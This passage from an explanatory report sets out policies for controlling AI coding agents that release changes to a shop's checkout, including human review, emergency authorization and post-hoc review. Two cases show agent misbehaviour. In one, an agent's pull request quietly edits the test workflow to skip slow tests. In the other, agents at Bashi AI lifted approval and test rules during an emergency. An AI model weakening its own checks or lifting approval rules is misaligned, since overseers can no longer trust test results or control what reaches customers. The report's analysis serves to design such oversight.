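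At Ona, a person still clicks the merge button. Every merge seems to deploy, because the weekly deployments Ona reports equal its four-week merge total divided by four. If so, that click is the last human decision before a change reaches customers. Supporters of universal approval would accept it only if the person looked at the change first, which for a new color could mean glancing at a screenshot.

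If the shop had switched to a new model the day before, the agent's record on styling changes would no longer count. The policy would then send the color change to a person too.

### A feature that edits its own tests

The agent adds a paid gift-wrapping option to the checkout. In the same pull request, it edits the test workflow to skip a slow group of tests. The pull request passes its tests, but under settings the agent chose, so the test condition blocks it. The human review condition also blocks it because the pull request changes a release check. NIST recommends change control for testing tools and processes because a bad edit to them can produce false results.

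The simplest solution is to split the pull request:

1. The agent submits the gift-wrapping code alone, and the pipeline tests it with the existing workflow.
2. The agent submits the workflow edit separately, and a person who didn't request it decides whether the shop can do without the slow tests.

Ona's policy sends any change to the pipeline's configuration to a person. A team that relies on machine review could still leave the workflow edit to several AI reviewers. That seems unwise, because a mistake in the edit would weaken the tests for every later change.

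The approaches also differ on the gift-wrapping code once it is separate. It adds a charge to the order, so a team that classifies payments as high-risk would have a person review it. A team following Monperrus could treat it as a routine small feature and release it on an agent's approval.

### A migration that drops a column

The shop has finished moving its discounts from pounds to pence, and the agent proposes deleting the old pounds column. Supporters of all three approaches should block the deletion. The argument for relying on recovery doesn't apply, because reinstalling the old code won't bring the column back. Monperrus also still requires human approval for high-risk changes, which should include deleting customer records.

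The shop can release the migration after four steps:

1. The team checks the database's logs to confirm that nothing has read the column for at least a month, which includes the month-end reports.
2. It exports the column to storage that the agent can't reach, and restores it to a test copy of the database.
3. A person who neither wrote nor requested the migration reads the exact command and the number of affected records, and accepts that older versions of the code will stop working.
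4. The pipeline runs that command and no other.

The approaches differ only in how much else a person has to read. Under machine review, AI reviewers could check the command for mistakes, so the person would only have to decide whether the shop can do without the column.

A fixed rule should identify this kind of change, because a model like Vercel's can label it LOW. Ona's policy sends every database migration to a person. This also delays harmless migrations that only add a column, but those are probably too rare for the delay to matter. Nobody should waive the backup, since keeping an unused column for another week does the shop almost no harm.

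### An urgent fix at night

The last change comes during an outage:

1. At 02:40, the checkout stops accepting payments. An alert pages the on-call engineer and starts the agent.
2. At 02:44, the agent rolls back the previous evening's release, which its authorization allows. Payments still fail, because the shop's payment provider has changed the format of its replies.
3. At 02:52, the agent submits a three-line fix with a test that reproduces the failure. AI reviewers and a short set of tests approve it by 02:56.
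4. The engineer reads the fix and the results, and approves that version at 03:01.
5. After a ten-minute canary release, the pipeline releases the fix to everyone at 03:11.

The agent hasn't qualified for payment fixes and has no authorization to release this one, so it can't proceed alone. Payment code is also high-risk, so the policy requires an independent review. The engineer can issue a one-time authorization and postpone the full review.

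A team that relies on machine review might skip the fourth step. Monperrus argues that agents apply the same scrutiny at 3 am on a Sunday as on a Monday morning. An engineer who has just woken up is unlikely to do so. But Monperrus makes an exception for regulated code, which could include a shop's payment code.

At its average rate of 2,000 orders a day, the shop would lose about seven orders during the engineer's five minutes, and probably fewer at night. That small loss is worth accepting for a chance to notice that the fix might charge customers twice. If nobody answered until 09:00, the shop would lose about 500 orders at that rate. The owner should name a second person to call, and could also authorize the agent in advance to take a rehearsed, reversible action such as switching to another payment provider.

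### How established standards treat emergencies

Change-management standards shorten the usual process in an emergency but don't cancel it. NIST says that unscheduled changes are "still managed and controlled", and that the group responsible for approving changes should review them as soon as practical afterwards. According to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, an organization using ITIL 4, a widely used framework for running IT services, assesses and authorizes an emergency change more quickly than usual, then documents and fully reviews it afterwards.

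Bank examiners in the United States used similar guidance. FFIEC's *Emergency Modifications* called for shortened request, evaluation and approval procedures. It also called for testing before release whenever possible and a detailed evaluation as soon as possible afterwards. Regulators have since replaced the 2004 booklet that contained this guidance (OCC, *FFIEC Information Technology Examination Handbook*, 2024).

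### Who may authorize an emergency release

According to BMC, which sells service-management software, ITIL 4 allows a separate and usually smaller group to authorize emergency changes because it can decide faster. The shop's group could be the on-call engineer and one deputy, both named in advance. Because the alert starts the agent, the engineer isn't approving their own request. If the engineer had asked for the fix, the later review by a second person would matter even more.

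Barnes and colleagues warn that unclear authority between an agent and an on-call engineer can delay the response or lead to conflicting actions. Once the engineer joins, the agent should therefore act only on the engineer's instructions.

The agent can't get approval by asking in an unattended session. Anthropic says Claude Code denies an action that needs confirmation if nobody can answer. The engineer should instead approve an emergency ticket for the exact version, from an account the agent can't use.

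If the outage also affects the ticket system, the engineer can use the emergency credential reserved for people, release the fix personally and write down what happened.

### What can wait until later

Standards that say "as soon as possible" leave the owner to set a deadline. These would be reasonable for the shop:

| Condition | Needed before the emergency release | What may follow, and when |
|---|---|---|
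| Agent's record | The on-call engineer's approval instead | Nothing |
| Production authorization | A grant for one version, valid for an hour | Nothing |
| Tests | A test that reproduces the failure, and a short set of other tests | The full set, within an hour |
| Rollback | A working way back, and a backup if the fix touches data | A rehearsal of any new procedure, within a week |
| Human review | A short check by the on-call engineer | A full review by a second person, by the end of the next working day |
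| Acceptance record | Who approved which version, and when | The reasons and a timeline, by the end of the next working day |

Tests have the shortest deadline because they can run without waking anyone else. If the second person misses the review deadline, the pipeline should block all ordinary releases to the checkout until the review is complete. It shouldn't remove the fix automatically, because that could restart the outage.

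An emergency procedure should relax only the conditions it names. During Bashi AI's security work, agents lifted the approval rule for administrators and lifted the test requirement with it. One recorded emergency also covered 16 merges, so the shop should authorize each version separately.

Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to treat a change approved afterward under a recorded emergency procedure differently from one that was never approved. Blocking later releases to the same system would have forced someone to deal with the four changes at Bashi AI that were never approved.
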